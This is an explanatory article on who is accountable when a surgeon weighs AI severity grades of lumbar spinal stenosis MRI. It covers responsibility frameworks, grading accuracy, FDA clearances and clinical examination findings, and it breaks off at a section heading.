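# Accountability for AI-informed surgical decisions when the surgeon makes the final decision

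## What is being decided, and what does it mean to be accountable for it?

Accountability for AI-informed surgical decisions concerns who must answer for an operation, or for a refusal to operate, when the surgeon took into account software's grade of the patient's scan. This AI grade is the severity category, such as mild, moderate or severe, that the software assigns to a finding on the scan. The surgeon is the final decision-maker, with the authority to accept or reject the AI grade and to recommend or refuse the operation. Whoever is accountable for the decision must explain it to others and face consequences for it.

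The question involves medicine, law and moral philosophy. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe formal legal precedent as scarce. They regard the surgeon as the ultimate clinical decision-maker but think that liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, may also extend to the software's developer and the hospital that installed it.

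### An invented case

In a fictional case, a 68-year-old has leg pain when walking. A scan shows narrowing of the spinal canal at one level of the lumbar spine (the lower back). The hospital's software grades the narrowing "severe", but the radiologist grades it "moderate" from the same scan. The surgeon, who has both readings, examines the patient and finds normal strength and reflexes.

In version A, the surgeon recommends an operation, the patient agrees, and the patient is worse afterwards. In version B, the surgeon advises against operating, and the patient later loses strength in one foot.

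The case leaves open which reading was correct and whether the other choice would have turned out better. A real surgeon would often be just as uncertain, even years later, because no one can observe the same patient's outcome under both choices.

### The condition and the operation

In lumbar spinal stenosis, the spaces that the nerves of the lower back run through have become too narrow. Lurie and Tomkins-Lane (2016), in *Management of lumbar spinal stenosis*, attribute most cases to ageing, which makes the discs between the vertebrae lose height and bulge, the small joints at the back of the spine enlarge, and a ligament in the canal thicken. Standing upright narrows the canal further and bending forward opens it, so patients tend to get pain, numbness or weakness in the legs when they stand or walk, and feel better when they sit or lean on a shopping cart. A narrow canal on a scan is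 not enough to establish the condition, because many older people have one without symptoms.

Decompression is the operation that removes the bone or ligament pressing on the nerves. It relieves leg pain better than back pain.

Lurie and Tomkins-Lane describe surgery for lumbar stenosis as "almost always elective", meaning that the patient and surgeon can choose whether and when to do it. Rapid decline is rare. Reviews they cite suggest that about a third of patients improve and most of the others stay about the same for up to eight years. Surgery is often urgent, however, for a patient who is losing the use of a limb, according to OrthoInfo's patient guide *Deciding whether to have spine surgery*. The 68-year-old has normal strength on the day of the decision, so this exception does not apply. But according to the same guide, delaying surgery for months or years may leave the patient with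 a worse result than earlier surgery.

The benefit of decompression surgery is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* gives it only a weak recommendation, and only for selected patients. The recommendation relies on a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials with 1,658 patients, in which surgery showed no significant advantage in daily function at six months but a larger improvement at one and two years, and had more complications overall. Some patients in such trials also don't stay with their assigned treatment. Lurie and Tomkins-Lane report that in one trial comparing decompression with physiotherapy, 57% of the patients assigned to physiotherapy had the operation anyway, which makes the finding of no difference between the groups difficult to interpret. The George Institute's *SUrgery for Spinal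 Stenosis* (2025) describes a trial designed to avoid part of this problem by comparing decompression with placebo surgery.

With evidence like that, surgeons disagree. Rates of decompression vary eightfold between regions of the United States, and Lurie and Tomkins-Lane find that surgeons' preferences and enthusiasm often influence the choice more than anything about the patient. The neurosurgeon James Mooney told Becker's, in *The risk calculus behind saying yes to spine surgery*, that choosing whom to operate on is harder than operating, though he has a stake in the matter because he is helping to develop an AI platform for such decisions. Two patients with nearly identical scans may need different treatment because one wants relief from a single localised pain and the other has a much broader disability. Two competent surgeons could have given the 68-year-old opposite advice before any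 grading software existed, so a bad outcome cannot by itself show that the advice was bad.

The operation is also hard to reverse. Decompression removes part of the spine's rear support and may leave the vertebrae unstable, according to *Influence of Posterior Decompression for Lumbar Spinal Canal Stenosis*. Reported rates of repeat surgery run from 1.6% to 41.3%, partly because follow-up periods ranged from three months to almost eighteen years. A decision not to operate is easier to change, at least until the nerve is damaged.

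Both of the invented endings happen to real patients. For version A, *Incidental dural tears associated with worse clinical outcomes* (Alhaug, Dolatowski and colleagues, 2022) used a Norwegian register to study 8,919 patients who answered a questionnaire a year after stenosis surgery. Of these, 20.6% rated themselves unchanged or worse, and 5.9% chose "much worse" or "worse than ever". A quarter of the patients on the register did not answer, and the register has no comparison group without surgery, so these figures cannot show how many patients were worse because of the operation. The best-known mishap in this surgery is a tear in the membrane around the nerves, and 1,708 of the 1,829 patients with a failed result had no recorded tear. Although surgeons under-report such tears, it seems likely that most disappointing operations involve no obvious technical error, which is a reason to examine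 the decision to operate.

The evidence for version B is thinner. *The factors of deterioration in long-term clinical course* (Tsubosaka, Kaneyama and colleagues, 2018) followed 60 patients in Japan for an average of 7.3 years after non-surgical treatment had eased their symptoms. Of these, 26 deteriorated, 10 of them with new or worsening paralysis, and 19 of the 26 then had surgery. Because the patients had been ill enough to need a hospital stay, and 22 had muscle weakness at the start, 10 in 60 is at best a rough guide to the risk of paralysis for someone with normal strength.

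### Who shaped the decision

Before the surgeon reads the word "severe", several other people and organisations have contributed to that result. Hashimoto and colleagues sort the risks of surgical AI by whether they come from the system, the clinician using it or the institution deploying it. The invented case also involves a regulator, a radiologist and a patient.

| Contributor | What they controlled |
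|---|---|
| Developer | The scans used for training, the line between "moderate" and "severe", the testing, the warnings about known limits |
| Regulator | Entry to the market, the approved use, which later changes to the software need a fresh review |
| Hospital | The choice of software, its fit with local patients, staff training, updates, checks on performance over time |
| Radiologist | The written reading of the scan |
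| Surgeon | The examination, the weight given to each reading, the recommendation, the operation itself |
| Patient | The account of the symptoms, the goals of treatment, consent |

No one on this list controlled the whole decision. The developer set the cutoff between "moderate" and "severe" without meeting the patient or knowing that the patient's reflexes were normal. The surgeon knew about the reflexes but, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out, may have had no feasible way to judge the quality of the data behind the software. It is unclear whose job it was to deal with the disagreement between the software and the radiologist. If the hospital never assigned that job, it fell to the surgeon.

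### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Asking which of these six was responsible for the harm combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a framework by computer scientists, lawyers and a philosopher at the University of York, separates four senses of "responsible", each with its own conditions. The four senses come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: a person may have caused the harm, may have had a duty attached to their role, may be legally liable, or may be morally responsible.

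Causing the harm is the least demanding of these, because a person need only be *a* cause. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Suppose that in version A the surgeon would have held off operating given only the radiologist's "moderate", and that the software's "severe" changed the decision. The software's grade is then a cause of the harm, and so is the developer's choice of where "severe" begins. Now suppose that the surgeon had decided to operate before opening the software's output and gave it no weight. In that case, neither the grade nor the developer is a cause. The scan, the grade and the injury are the same in both cases. Only the surgeon's reasoning differs, and there may be no record of it.

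Role-responsibility is the duty to do a certain job. The surgeon had the duty to decide what to recommend, the radiologist to read the scan, and the hospital to vet what it installed. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. These criteria count against vague assignments such as "the surgeon will catch the software's errors", which is easy to write into a policy but which no one may be able to carry out.

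In common-law countries such as England and the United States, liability for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of a kind the duty covers. Someone may therefore cause harm without being liable for it. If the surgeon in version A did what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done, which is roughly what lawyers call the standard of care, the patient has no negligence claim against the surgeon despite being worse off. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable. Under vicarious liability, an employer typically pays for its employee's negligence.

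Moral responsibility has two layers in the framework. A harm is attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. In version B, the surgeon could have chosen otherwise, but was a cause of the weak foot only if an operation would have prevented it. Whether the surgeon could have foreseen the weakness depends on the information available. Normal strength and a reading of "moderate" made it harder to foresee, while a grade of "severe" made it easier. The grade can therefore increase the surgeon's responsibility even when the surgeon rejects it.

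A person can be accountable in one of the four senses but not in another. Suppose that in version A the developer had found in its own tests that the software graded too high on scans from one type of machine, and had told nobody. The surgeon examined the patient with care, weighed both readings, explained the choice and operated well. The surgeon had the duty to decide and was a cause of the harm. The developer was also a cause if the inflated grade tipped the decision, and most of the blame belongs to the developer. The developer may be liable to pay compensation, or nobody may be if the patient cannot prove that a warning would have changed the surgeon's mind. A different surgeon might operate without examining the patient and get a good result. That surgeon is not liable, because there is no harm to compensate, but is open to blame because the decision was careless.

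The software itself can only have a task and be a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons, or be blamed, because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. "The AI got it wrong" may be true as a statement about causes, but duty, liability and blame remain matters for people and institutions.

Accountability, as defined at the start, covers all of these senses. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame, but they also hold that anyone to whom a harm is attributable can fairly be asked for their reasons, blameworthy or not. On that view, the surgeon in version A owes the patient an explanation even if the decision was good. Whether the surgeon should also face consequences is a separate question. The developer made choices too and owes reasons for them, though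 a patient is much less likely to know whom to ask about those.

### Software that informs, recommends or acts

All of this assumes software that only informs, by returning a grade such as "severe". Software that recommends would return something like "decompression advised", and software that acts would carry out a step without waiting for a person's approval. Hashimoto and colleagues cover the whole range, from decision support to autonomous functions during an operation. The worked example in Porter and colleagues involves software that acts. A crewless ship loses contact with its operator on shore, its collision-avoidance system fails to classify an obstacle, and people die. Nobody on shore could have sent a command in time, whereas the surgeon in the invented case could have overruled the grade at any point, and did so in version B.

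A framework that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 makes a related distinction. It bases the risk category of medical software on how serious the patient's condition is and on whether the software's output informs clinical management, drives it, or serves to treat or diagnose. A severity grade does not fit neatly into any one of these three uses, because it looks like part of a diagnosis but a careful surgeon uses it as one piece of information among several.

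Porter and colleagues cite a proposal that health services should use only tools that present information, not ones that make recommendations, until lawmakers have revised product liability for AI, because a clinician who follows a mistaken recommendation risks bearing all of the liability for it. The proposal depends on distinguishing the two kinds of tool, but a grade can encourage surgery without recommending it. Lurie and Tomkins-Lane report a systematic review in which patients with pronounced narrowing of the central canal rated their results after surgery more highly. A surgeon who knows this may take "severe" as a reason to operate, although it is unclear whether the same patients would also have done better without an operation.

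## How does an AI system grade a scan, and how often is the grade wrong?

In the hypothetical case, the surgeon sees only the word "severe". The software produced that grade in several steps, and an error at any step could have changed it.

The AI system starts with a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, which is a stack of thin pictures of the lower back. Some show the spine from the side and others in cross-section. On the kind of MRI that most grading systems use, fluid looks bright, so a roomy spinal canal appears as a bright bag with dark nerve roots inside.

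### From pictures to a category

The software first finds and labels the vertebrae so that it can report on each level, such as the gap between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae. It then outlines either the spinal canal or the dural sac, the membrane that holds the nerves and fluid. Last, it assigns each level a grade. DeepSpine, a system from two Boston hospitals, works roughly this way, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Early mistakes carry through to the final result, so if the software miscounts the vertebrae, it may attach a correct grade to the wrong level.

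Software can assign the grade in two ways. One is to measure the canal and compare the result with a cutoff. *Artificial intelligence for segmentation and classification in lumbar spinal stenosis* (Verheijen, Kapogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of such software, and in one of them "severe" meant a dural sac with a cross-section below 130 square millimetres. The other way is to have a neural network grade the whole image. Its developers train it on scans that people have already graded, adjusting it until its outputs match those grades. For a new scan, the network scores each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the AI grade. A scan that scores 51% for "severe" and 49% for "moderate" therefore gets the same label as one that scores 99% for "severe".

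Most systems copy a scale that doctors already use. *Multi-Task Deep Learning Model for Automated Detection and Severity Grading* (Udomluck, Cholamjiak and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a version of the Schizas grades, which depend on how the nerves and fluid look rather than on a measurement. In grade A (mild), the nerve roots are well separated and the fluid around them is visible. In grade B (moderate), the roots begin to cluster and there is less fluid. In grade C (severe), the roots are compressed and the fluid is no longer visible. In grade D (extreme), the individual roots cannot be told apart, and the fat that normally lies around the sac has disappeared.

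The same word can mean different things on different scales. The public collection of graded scans that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) assembled for a 2024 competition has only three categories: normal or mild, moderate, and severe. A canal graded "extreme" on the Schizas scale can be graded no higher than "severe" on the RSNA's. Stuart Pomerantz, who presented DeepSpine, told an audience that radiologists sometimes mix several scales and add their own modifications, AuntMinnie reported. In the invented case, the software's "severe" and the radiologist's "moderate" could describe the same degree of narrowing.

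A grade also covers only the places that the system examines. *SpineNetV2* (2022) describes the second version of SpineNet, a research system that grades the central canal in four categories but the openings through which the nerves leave the spine in only two, narrowed or not. *SpineReport* (2026) points out that SpineNet does not grade the lateral recesses, the side channels of the canal. In *Accurate prediction of lumbar microdecompression level with an automated MRI grading system* (2021), Roller, Boutin and colleagues ran SpineNet on the scans of 141 patients who had undergone decompression at one level, and it found no central narrowing in 32 of them. Some of the 32 may have had narrowing in the lateral recesses instead.

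### Where the right answer comes from

To train or test a grading system, developers need a correct grade for each scan, which nearly always comes from human readers. *DeepSPINE* (2018) describes a language program that extracted grades for the first DeepSpine from the written reports of 57 radiologists. The RSNA had experts grade its scans, which came from 2,697 patients at eight institutions in six countries, according to *Disc-Centric Contrastive Learning for Lumbar Spine Severity Grading* (2026). Udomluck and colleagues had one specialist regrade their training scans. An AI grade therefore counts as wrong when it differs from the human readers' grade.

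The readers also differ from each other. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two readers each call 20 of 100 levels severe and agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 20 levels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The 80% figure sounds much better because it includes agreement expected by chance.

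For human readers using the published stenosis scales, Verheijen and colleagues cite kappas from 0.323 to 0.702. Training helps only a little. Eydis (2026), in *Study backs standardized MRI reporting for spinal stenosis*, reports an experiment at Hofstra University in which 37 physicians from six specialties graded 114 levels before and after a course on a standardised scale. Their accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.2%, so they still missed the reference grade on almost two levels in five.

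A newer version of DeepSpine, built from 54,739 MRIs from the Boston area, reached a kappa of 0.797 for the central canal, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. That is higher than any of the figures for human readers, but the scans were different, and software that has learned how one region's radiologists grade may agree with them more than two radiologists from different places agree with each other. The same report gives 97.6% accuracy "within one severity class". That measure treats a moderate canal graded severe as correct, so it would hide the disagreement that the surgeon in the invented case has to resolve.

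When the software and the radiologist disagree, either may be wrong. *Reliability Analysis of Deep Learning Algorithms for Reporting of Routine Lumbar MRI* (Lewandrowski, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2020) compared an early system called RadBot with radiologists' routine reports. The researchers treated the reports as correct when calculating their statistics, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether RadBot or the radiologists had caused the discrepancies.

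### Software that copies a decision

Some software learns from surgeons' advice instead of graded scans. For one hybrid model, five spine surgeons read 500 short descriptions of invented patients and scored each from 0 (do not operate) to 100 (definitely operate). The developers treated the average score as the right answer. They then combined a model trained on those scores with one they had built from published research and expert opinion.

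The hybrid came closer to the surgeons' average than the individual surgeons did. But the developers had trained it to predict that average and had first removed the tenth of the vignettes on which the surgeons disagreed most, which makes the result less impressive. Those are the cases in which a surgeon would most want a second opinion. The five surgeons agreed only moderately, and one of them leaned towards surgery throughout.

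A grading system can be wrong about the canal. The hybrid model can predict the surgeons' advice perfectly and still be wrong about the patient, because the vignettes did not include outcomes. If the surgeons who supply the scores recommend surgery too often, the model will too. Surgeons differ widely in how readily they operate, so the model's recommendations depend heavily on which surgeons supply the scores.

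### Tests on scans from elsewhere

The most informative test of a grading system uses scans from a hospital that wasn't involved in its training. On scans from a hospital that was, a system can do well by learning the quirks of one scanner or one group of readers. Verheijen and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2023 and found that few systems had been tested on scans from an outside hospital. They rated only three of the 27 studies as having a low risk of bias.

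Results since then vary widely. *M-SCAN* (Batra, Gumber and Kumar, 2025) reports an area under the curve of 0.971 on a single collection of 1,975 scans. For a two-way question such as "narrowed or not", this figure is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen narrowed canal than to a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would get 0.5. When the developers of SpineReport, a rival tool, ran SpineNet on 272 of their own patients, it got 0.59, and its scores had almost no relation to the radiologists' grades (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). Rivals have a reason to publish such a result, and a different scanner or grading scale may account for some of it. But a hospital that installed SpineNet because of its earlier results could have received similarly poor grades without noticing.

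Udomluck and colleagues report the best recent figure for the lumbar canal on outside scans, an accuracy of 95.6%, but the evidence for it is weak. They describe the work as "multi-center external validation" in their title, but the outside scans came from one Thai hospital with one model of scanner. They give the number of scans as 100 in one place and as 70 (ten for each of seven grades) in another. None of the four accuracies in their summary is possible with 100 or 70 scans, though all four are possible with 90. A test with equal numbers in every grade also doesn't reflect a clinic, where severe narrowing is much rarer than mild.

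For the neck, *Feasibility of fully automatic assessment of cervical canal stenosis using MRI* reports that, on outside scans, the software had a sensitivity of 100% (the share of affected cases it flags) and a specificity of 86.3% (the share of unaffected cases it does not flag). A surgeon also needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which neither number gives alone.

### How many "severe" grades are false alarms

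If a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity grades 1,000 levels, of which 100 are truly severe, it correctly flags 90 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, which adds another 90, so half of its 180 "severe" grades are wrong.

The proportion depends heavily on how common severe narrowing is among the scans:

| Truly severe, per 1,000 levels | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Severe levels missed |
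|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% | 20 |

Both ends of the table are realistic. *Segmentation Pre-training for Label-Efficient Lumbar Spine Degeneration Grading* (2026) reports that only 2.0% of levels were severe in Genodisc, the six-centre collection SpineNet's developers used for training. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Lumbar Stenosis Classification on MRI*, Cina, Jutzeler and colleagues (2025) ran SpineNet on scans from 1,689 patients at a Zurich spine clinic. The patients' average age was 72, and 20% of the cases were severe. A 68-year-old who sees a surgeon about leg pain is more like the Zurich patients. The calculation is still somewhat optimistic for such a clinic, because borderline canals are common there and harder to grade, which may lower sensitivity and specificity.

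A lumbar scan normally covers five disc levels, and the software can raise a false alarm at each one. If no level is severe and errors at different levels are independent, a system with 90% specificity per level will call at least one level severe in 41% of patients.

In the invented case, the software grades the level "severe" and the radiologist grades it "moderate". If the two are equally good at telling severe from non-severe levels and make their mistakes independently, their grades cancel out. The chance that the level is severe is then the same as before anyone read the scan, which is 20% in a clinic like the one in Zurich. The chance is lower if the radiologist is the better reader and higher if the software is. To know which is better, the surgeon would need accuracy figures for both on patients like this one, and most hospitals probably don't have them.

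### What regulators have cleared

In 2024, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared three products that analyse lumbar MRI, each for a narrower use than "grading" suggests. In August, it cleared version 3 of CoLumbo, from the Bulgarian company Smart Soft Healthcare (FDA, 2024). In October, it cleared a "lumbar spine reader" from Remedy Logic, which also supported the developers of the vignette model (FDA, 2024). It cleared MSKai in December, according to a copy of the clearance letter published by Innolitics. Other products may have been cleared since.

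All three are cleared to measure the spine and draft reports for a doctor to check, but not to diagnose or recommend treatment. The stated use of each makes the user responsible for confirming the measurements. They entered the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. All three comparisons involve an earlier version of CoLumbo. The companies tested their software against expert measurements on scans from 100, 200 and 238 patients respectively, and none ran a clinical study in people. The clearances are therefore evidence that the software measures about as well as the experts, within set limits, but not that surgeons decide better with it or that patients do better.

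CoLumbo labels measurements as out of range, but each user confirms or sets the thresholds, and the software stores them in that user's own settings. Two surgeons in the same hospital could therefore get different labels from the same scan. With a product like this, the surgeon or radiologist would partly determine the line between "moderate" and "severe", and may have accepted the default settings without looking at them.

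### Errors that a surgeon is unlikely to see

In testing, Remedy Logic's product measured the area of the dural sac with an average error of 17.2 square millimetres, within the agreed limit of 20. But because the cutoff for a severe grade is 130 square millimetres, an error of that size could still cause a severe case with a true area of 120 to be measured as 137 and graded non-severe. The product's accuracy generally held across scanner makers, ages, sexes and racial groups, but the FDA summary states that it did not hold for the area of the dural sac on Philips scanners or in patients over 51.

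The second exception covers most people with lumbar stenosis, including the 68-year-old. Only 68 of the 200 test patients were over 50, while 43 were between 18 and 21, an age at which the condition is rare. The problem with Philips scanners may be due more to one model than to the brand, because 21 of the 38 Philips scans came from a model with a very weak magnet. *Ordinal Deep Learning for Lumbar Foraminal Stenosis Grading on Sagittal MRI* describes a system for the nerve openings that performed similarly across scanner makers, which suggests such problems can be avoided, although the system has not yet been tested externally. A surgeon reading a report sees only a number or a category. To learn that it is less reliable for this patient, the surgeon would have to find the regulator's summary and know which scanner the hospital had used.

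Updates are just as hard to notice. Between versions 2 and 3, CoLumbo's makers added many measurements and removed scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) and fractures from the list of conditions the software does not support. A surgeon who had learned the old version's limits would be wrong about the new one's. That update went through a new review, but not every change has to. The FDA letter requires the manufacturer to review, approve and document all design changes, even those that don't need the agency's clearance, and the manufacturer keeps those records. After a small update, the same scan could get a different grade, and the surgeon's report need not show why.

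The last of these errors is a confident label on a borderline scan, like the one that scores 51% for "severe". Cina and colleagues in Zurich tried to fix this with conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of categories, such as "moderate or severe", instead of just one. The developers use half of the patients to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right category 80% of the time, then check this on the other half. With the simplest version, the sets always contained the right category when there was no stenosis, but missed it in 33% of mild cases and 38% of moderate ones. A version with a separate threshold for each category reached about 80% for all four, but needed sets that averaged up to 2.4 categories, which suggests that a single label can hide considerable doubt. If the software in the invented case had returned "moderate or severe", the surgeon would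 have seen that it did not clearly contradict the radiologist.

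## How do the neurological examination and other tests enter the decision to operate?

Even if the radiologist looks again and agrees with the software that the 68-year-old's canal is severely narrow, operating could still be a mistake. The grade describes the shape of the canal, but surgeons decompress a spine to relieve symptoms or prevent nerve damage, and a narrow canal may be causing neither. To find out, the surgeon has to ask about the pain, examine the legs and sometimes order other tests.

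### Severe narrowing in people without the syndrome

In *Factors associated with lumbar spinal stenosis in a large-scale, population-based cohort*, Maeda, Hashizume and colleagues (2018) scanned 968 volunteers from two Japanese communities, whether or not they had symptoms. Their average age was 66. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the scans, classing narrowing as "severe" if the canal had lost more than two-thirds of its normal area. Of the 288 people with severe narrowing somewhere in the lower back, only 52 (18%) had symptoms of lumbar stenosis. Of the 451 with moderate narrowing, 36 (8%) did.

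In the same data, severe narrowing was also common on the scans of people without the syndrome, appearing in 236 of 876 (27%). Estimates from other populations vary widely. *Current concepts and recent advances in understanding and managing lumbar spine stenosis* reports severe narrowing in 8.4% to 30.4% of adults over 40.

Narrowing also had little association with disability in the Japanese volunteers. *Is radiographic lumbar spinal stenosis associated with the quality of life?* compared their scores on the Oswestry Disability Index, a questionnaire that runs from 0% (no disability) to 100%. The average was 12.9% in people with severe narrowing, 13.1% in those with moderate narrowing and 11.7% in those with less narrowing, and these differences could be due to chance. However, most of the volunteers were fairly well, so there was little disability for narrowing to explain.

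### Severity and pain in patients who are ill enough for surgery

The link between narrowing of the spinal canal and symptoms is no clearer in patients about to have an operation. *Visually assessed severity of lumbar spinal canal stenosis is paradoxically associated with leg pain and objective walking ability* reports on 80 patients whose symptoms were bad enough to justify surgery. Those with moderate narrowing had more leg pain than those with severe narrowing (7.33 versus 5.80 on a ten-point scale) and walked a shorter distance on a treadmill (421 metres versus 646).

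The way surgeons choose patients probably explains much of the result, so it would be wrong to conclude that a tighter canal hurts less. If surgeons readily offer surgery to someone with a severe scan, but to someone with a moderate scan only when the pain is very bad, the moderate patients awaiting surgery will be in more pain. Other studies have found the expected link between a tighter canal and worse symptoms, including one of 88 outpatients in which a smaller dural sac was associated with a shorter walking distance. The evidence is mixed, and any relationship is too weak for a surgeon to infer one patient's pain from the grade.

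Posture may be part of the reason. Maeda and colleagues scanned people lying on their backs, as most hospitals do, so the scans missed the extra narrowing that comes with standing. Nerve health may matter too. Among the volunteers with moderate narrowing, 25% of those with symptoms had diabetes, compared with 6.4% of those without. Diabetes might make nerves less tolerant of pressure, or it might damage them by itself and produce symptoms that doctors mistake for stenosis.

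Torres and Patel (2026), in *Why MRI classification systems improve spinal stenosis care*, describe a 35-year-old woman with severe stenosis on her scan but no symptoms, and a patient of similar age with moderate stenosis and disabling back pain. They still want radiologists everywhere to use standard grades, because a good scale prompts a doctor to ask where the narrowing is and whether it fits the symptoms. This is a reasonable defence of grading, but it depends on doctors actually asking those questions.

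### Does a worse grade predict more benefit?

The severity of narrowing might predict who will do well after surgery, even if it is a poor guide to present pain. *Preoperative MRI Findings Predict Two-Year Postoperative Clinical Outcome in Lumbar Spinal Stenosis* found that two years after their operations, patients with severe narrowing had less pain and were more satisfied than patients with moderate narrowing. But the moderate group also improved significantly, so the result is no reason to refuse them surgery. If the severe group had less pain before surgery, as in the 80 patients above, having less pain afterward does not show that it improved more.

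Lewandrowski, Muraleedharan and colleagues tested RadBot's AI grade in this role in *Artificial Intelligence Comparison of the Radiologist Report With Endoscopic Predictors* (2020), which covered 88 keyhole decompressions in 65 patients with herniated discs. Each extra point on a ten-point severity scale multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.267 when the software did the scoring and by 1.264 when a radiologist did. The paper describes the two as nearly equally predictive, with figures of 86.4% and 86.2%. But 86.4% of the operations succeeded, so predicting success every time would have matched the software's figure. The software's score measured its confidence that narrowing was present, not how severe the narrowing was. Three of the seven authors worked for the company that developed the software.

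Both studies followed only people who had the operation, so neither can show that a high grade predicts *benefit*, meaning the difference between a patient's outcome with surgery and the same patient's outcome without it. Some patients improve without surgery, so a severely narrow canal might predict a good result in someone who would have recovered anyway. Measuring benefit requires a comparison group that did not have surgery, with enough patients in each grade.

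### What the history and examination add

Asking the patient questions often provides the most useful information. Lumbar stenosis typically causes leg pain that starts with walking and eases with sitting, called neurogenic claudication. *Clinical classification in low back pain* recommends a rule that counts five findings, all from the patient's history: age over 48, symptoms in both legs, leg pain worse than back pain, pain on walking or standing, and relief on sitting. Three or more suggest stenosis. The 68-year-old definitely has two, and the surgeon can ask about the other three in a minute.

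The neurological examination tests the nerves directly. Each nerve root supplies particular muscles and a particular patch of skin, so a weak ankle or a numb shin gives the surgeon a clue to which root is in trouble. A likelihood ratio expresses how much a finding should change the surgeon's mind. It is the probability of the finding in people with the condition divided by its probability in people without it:

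Ratio if the finding is present = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Ratio if the finding is absent = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, one below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. TheNNT's *Spinal Stenosis in the Elderly*, a summary for clinicians published in 2013, lists ratios for the lumbar syndrome. The sensitivity and specificity follow from them:

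| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogenic claudication | 82% | 78% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| No pain when seated | 47% | 94% | 7.4 | 0.57 |
| Pain eases on bending forward | 52% | 92% | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| Wide-based gait | 42% | 97% | 13 | 0.60 |
| Reduced vibration sense | 53% | 81% | 2.8 | 0.57 |
| Weakness | 47% | 78% | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| Absent ankle reflex | 47% | 78% | 2.1 | 0.69 |

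Weakness has a sensitivity of 47%, so more than half of people with the syndrome have normal strength. The surgeon's normal findings in the invented case are therefore weak evidence against stenosis. They matter more for the other purpose of surgery, which is preventing damage. A patient with normal strength and reflexes has no loss of movement for an operation to halt, so pain relief is the main reason to operate and the surgeon has time to decide.

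The ratios are less certain than they appear in the table. The plausible range for a wide-based gait runs from 1.9 to 95. For relief on bending forward, *Diagnosis Value of Patient Evaluation Components Applicable in Primary Care Settings* found ratios from 1.41 to 6.4. The evidence is also somewhat circular. No blood test or scan can settle whether someone has the syndrome, so researchers compare each finding with an expert's diagnosis, which is usually based on the same findings.

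When several spinal levels are narrow, the examination can also help the surgeon choose which to operate on. *Time Course of Asymptomatic Stenosis in Multiple Lumbar Spinal Stenosis* followed patients for five years after surgeons used neurological findings to choose the level. Some patients had a second narrow level just above it, which the surgeons did not operate on. That second level did not consistently cause symptoms later, and its appearance on the original scan did not predict who would need another operation. An AI grade of "severe" at a level that doesn't match the patient's symptoms is therefore a poor reason to extend the operation to that level.

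### Walking tests, nerve tests and injections

A treadmill test shows how far the patient can walk and what makes them stop. If the patient can walk much further when leaning forward, the spine is a likely cause of the pain, and *Clinical classification in low back pain* recommends this as a diagnostic sign. Blocked leg arteries also cause pain on walking, but leaning forward doesn't usually relieve it. Walking tests can also measure the results of surgery. In *Spinal decompression improves walking capacity in patients with lumbar spinal stenosis*, 98% of 101 patients had to stop because of pain when tested before surgery and fewer than a third did a year afterwards, though the study had no comparison group.

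Electrodiagnostic tests measure electrical activity in nerves and muscles. A doctor stimulates a nerve and times the signal, or puts a fine needle into a muscle and looks for the abnormal activity that follows when its nerve fibres die. The tests are most useful when something else might be damaging the nerves, such as diabetes, which tends to affect both feet regardless of which spinal level is narrow. Doctors don't usually need them to diagnose lumbar stenosis itself, and a normal result cannot rule it out, because a nerve can cause pain without having lost many fibres. It is not yet known whether the tests predict who will benefit from surgery. A trial listed on Veeva as *decompression vs physical training for the treatment of lumbar spinal stenosis* has this question as its main secondary aim.

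In a selective nerve root block, a doctor injects local anaesthetic around one nerve root. If the pain disappears for a few hours, that root is probably carrying it. Lewandrowski and colleagues used such blocks to confirm the painful level before operating, but gave no figures for the blocks' accuracy. The anaesthetic can spread to neighbouring roots, and some patients feel better after any injection, so a good response supports the diagnosis without proving it.

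Bedside tests are especially unreliable for narrowing of the side openings of the spine. *Clinical findings associated with diagnosing lumbar foraminal stenosis* reviewed studies of patients whose scans had confirmed the narrowing, and five common examination tests were positive in 9% to 88% of them. These figures cover only people with narrowing, so they do not show how often the same tests are positive in people without it.

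### When to operate on the lower back

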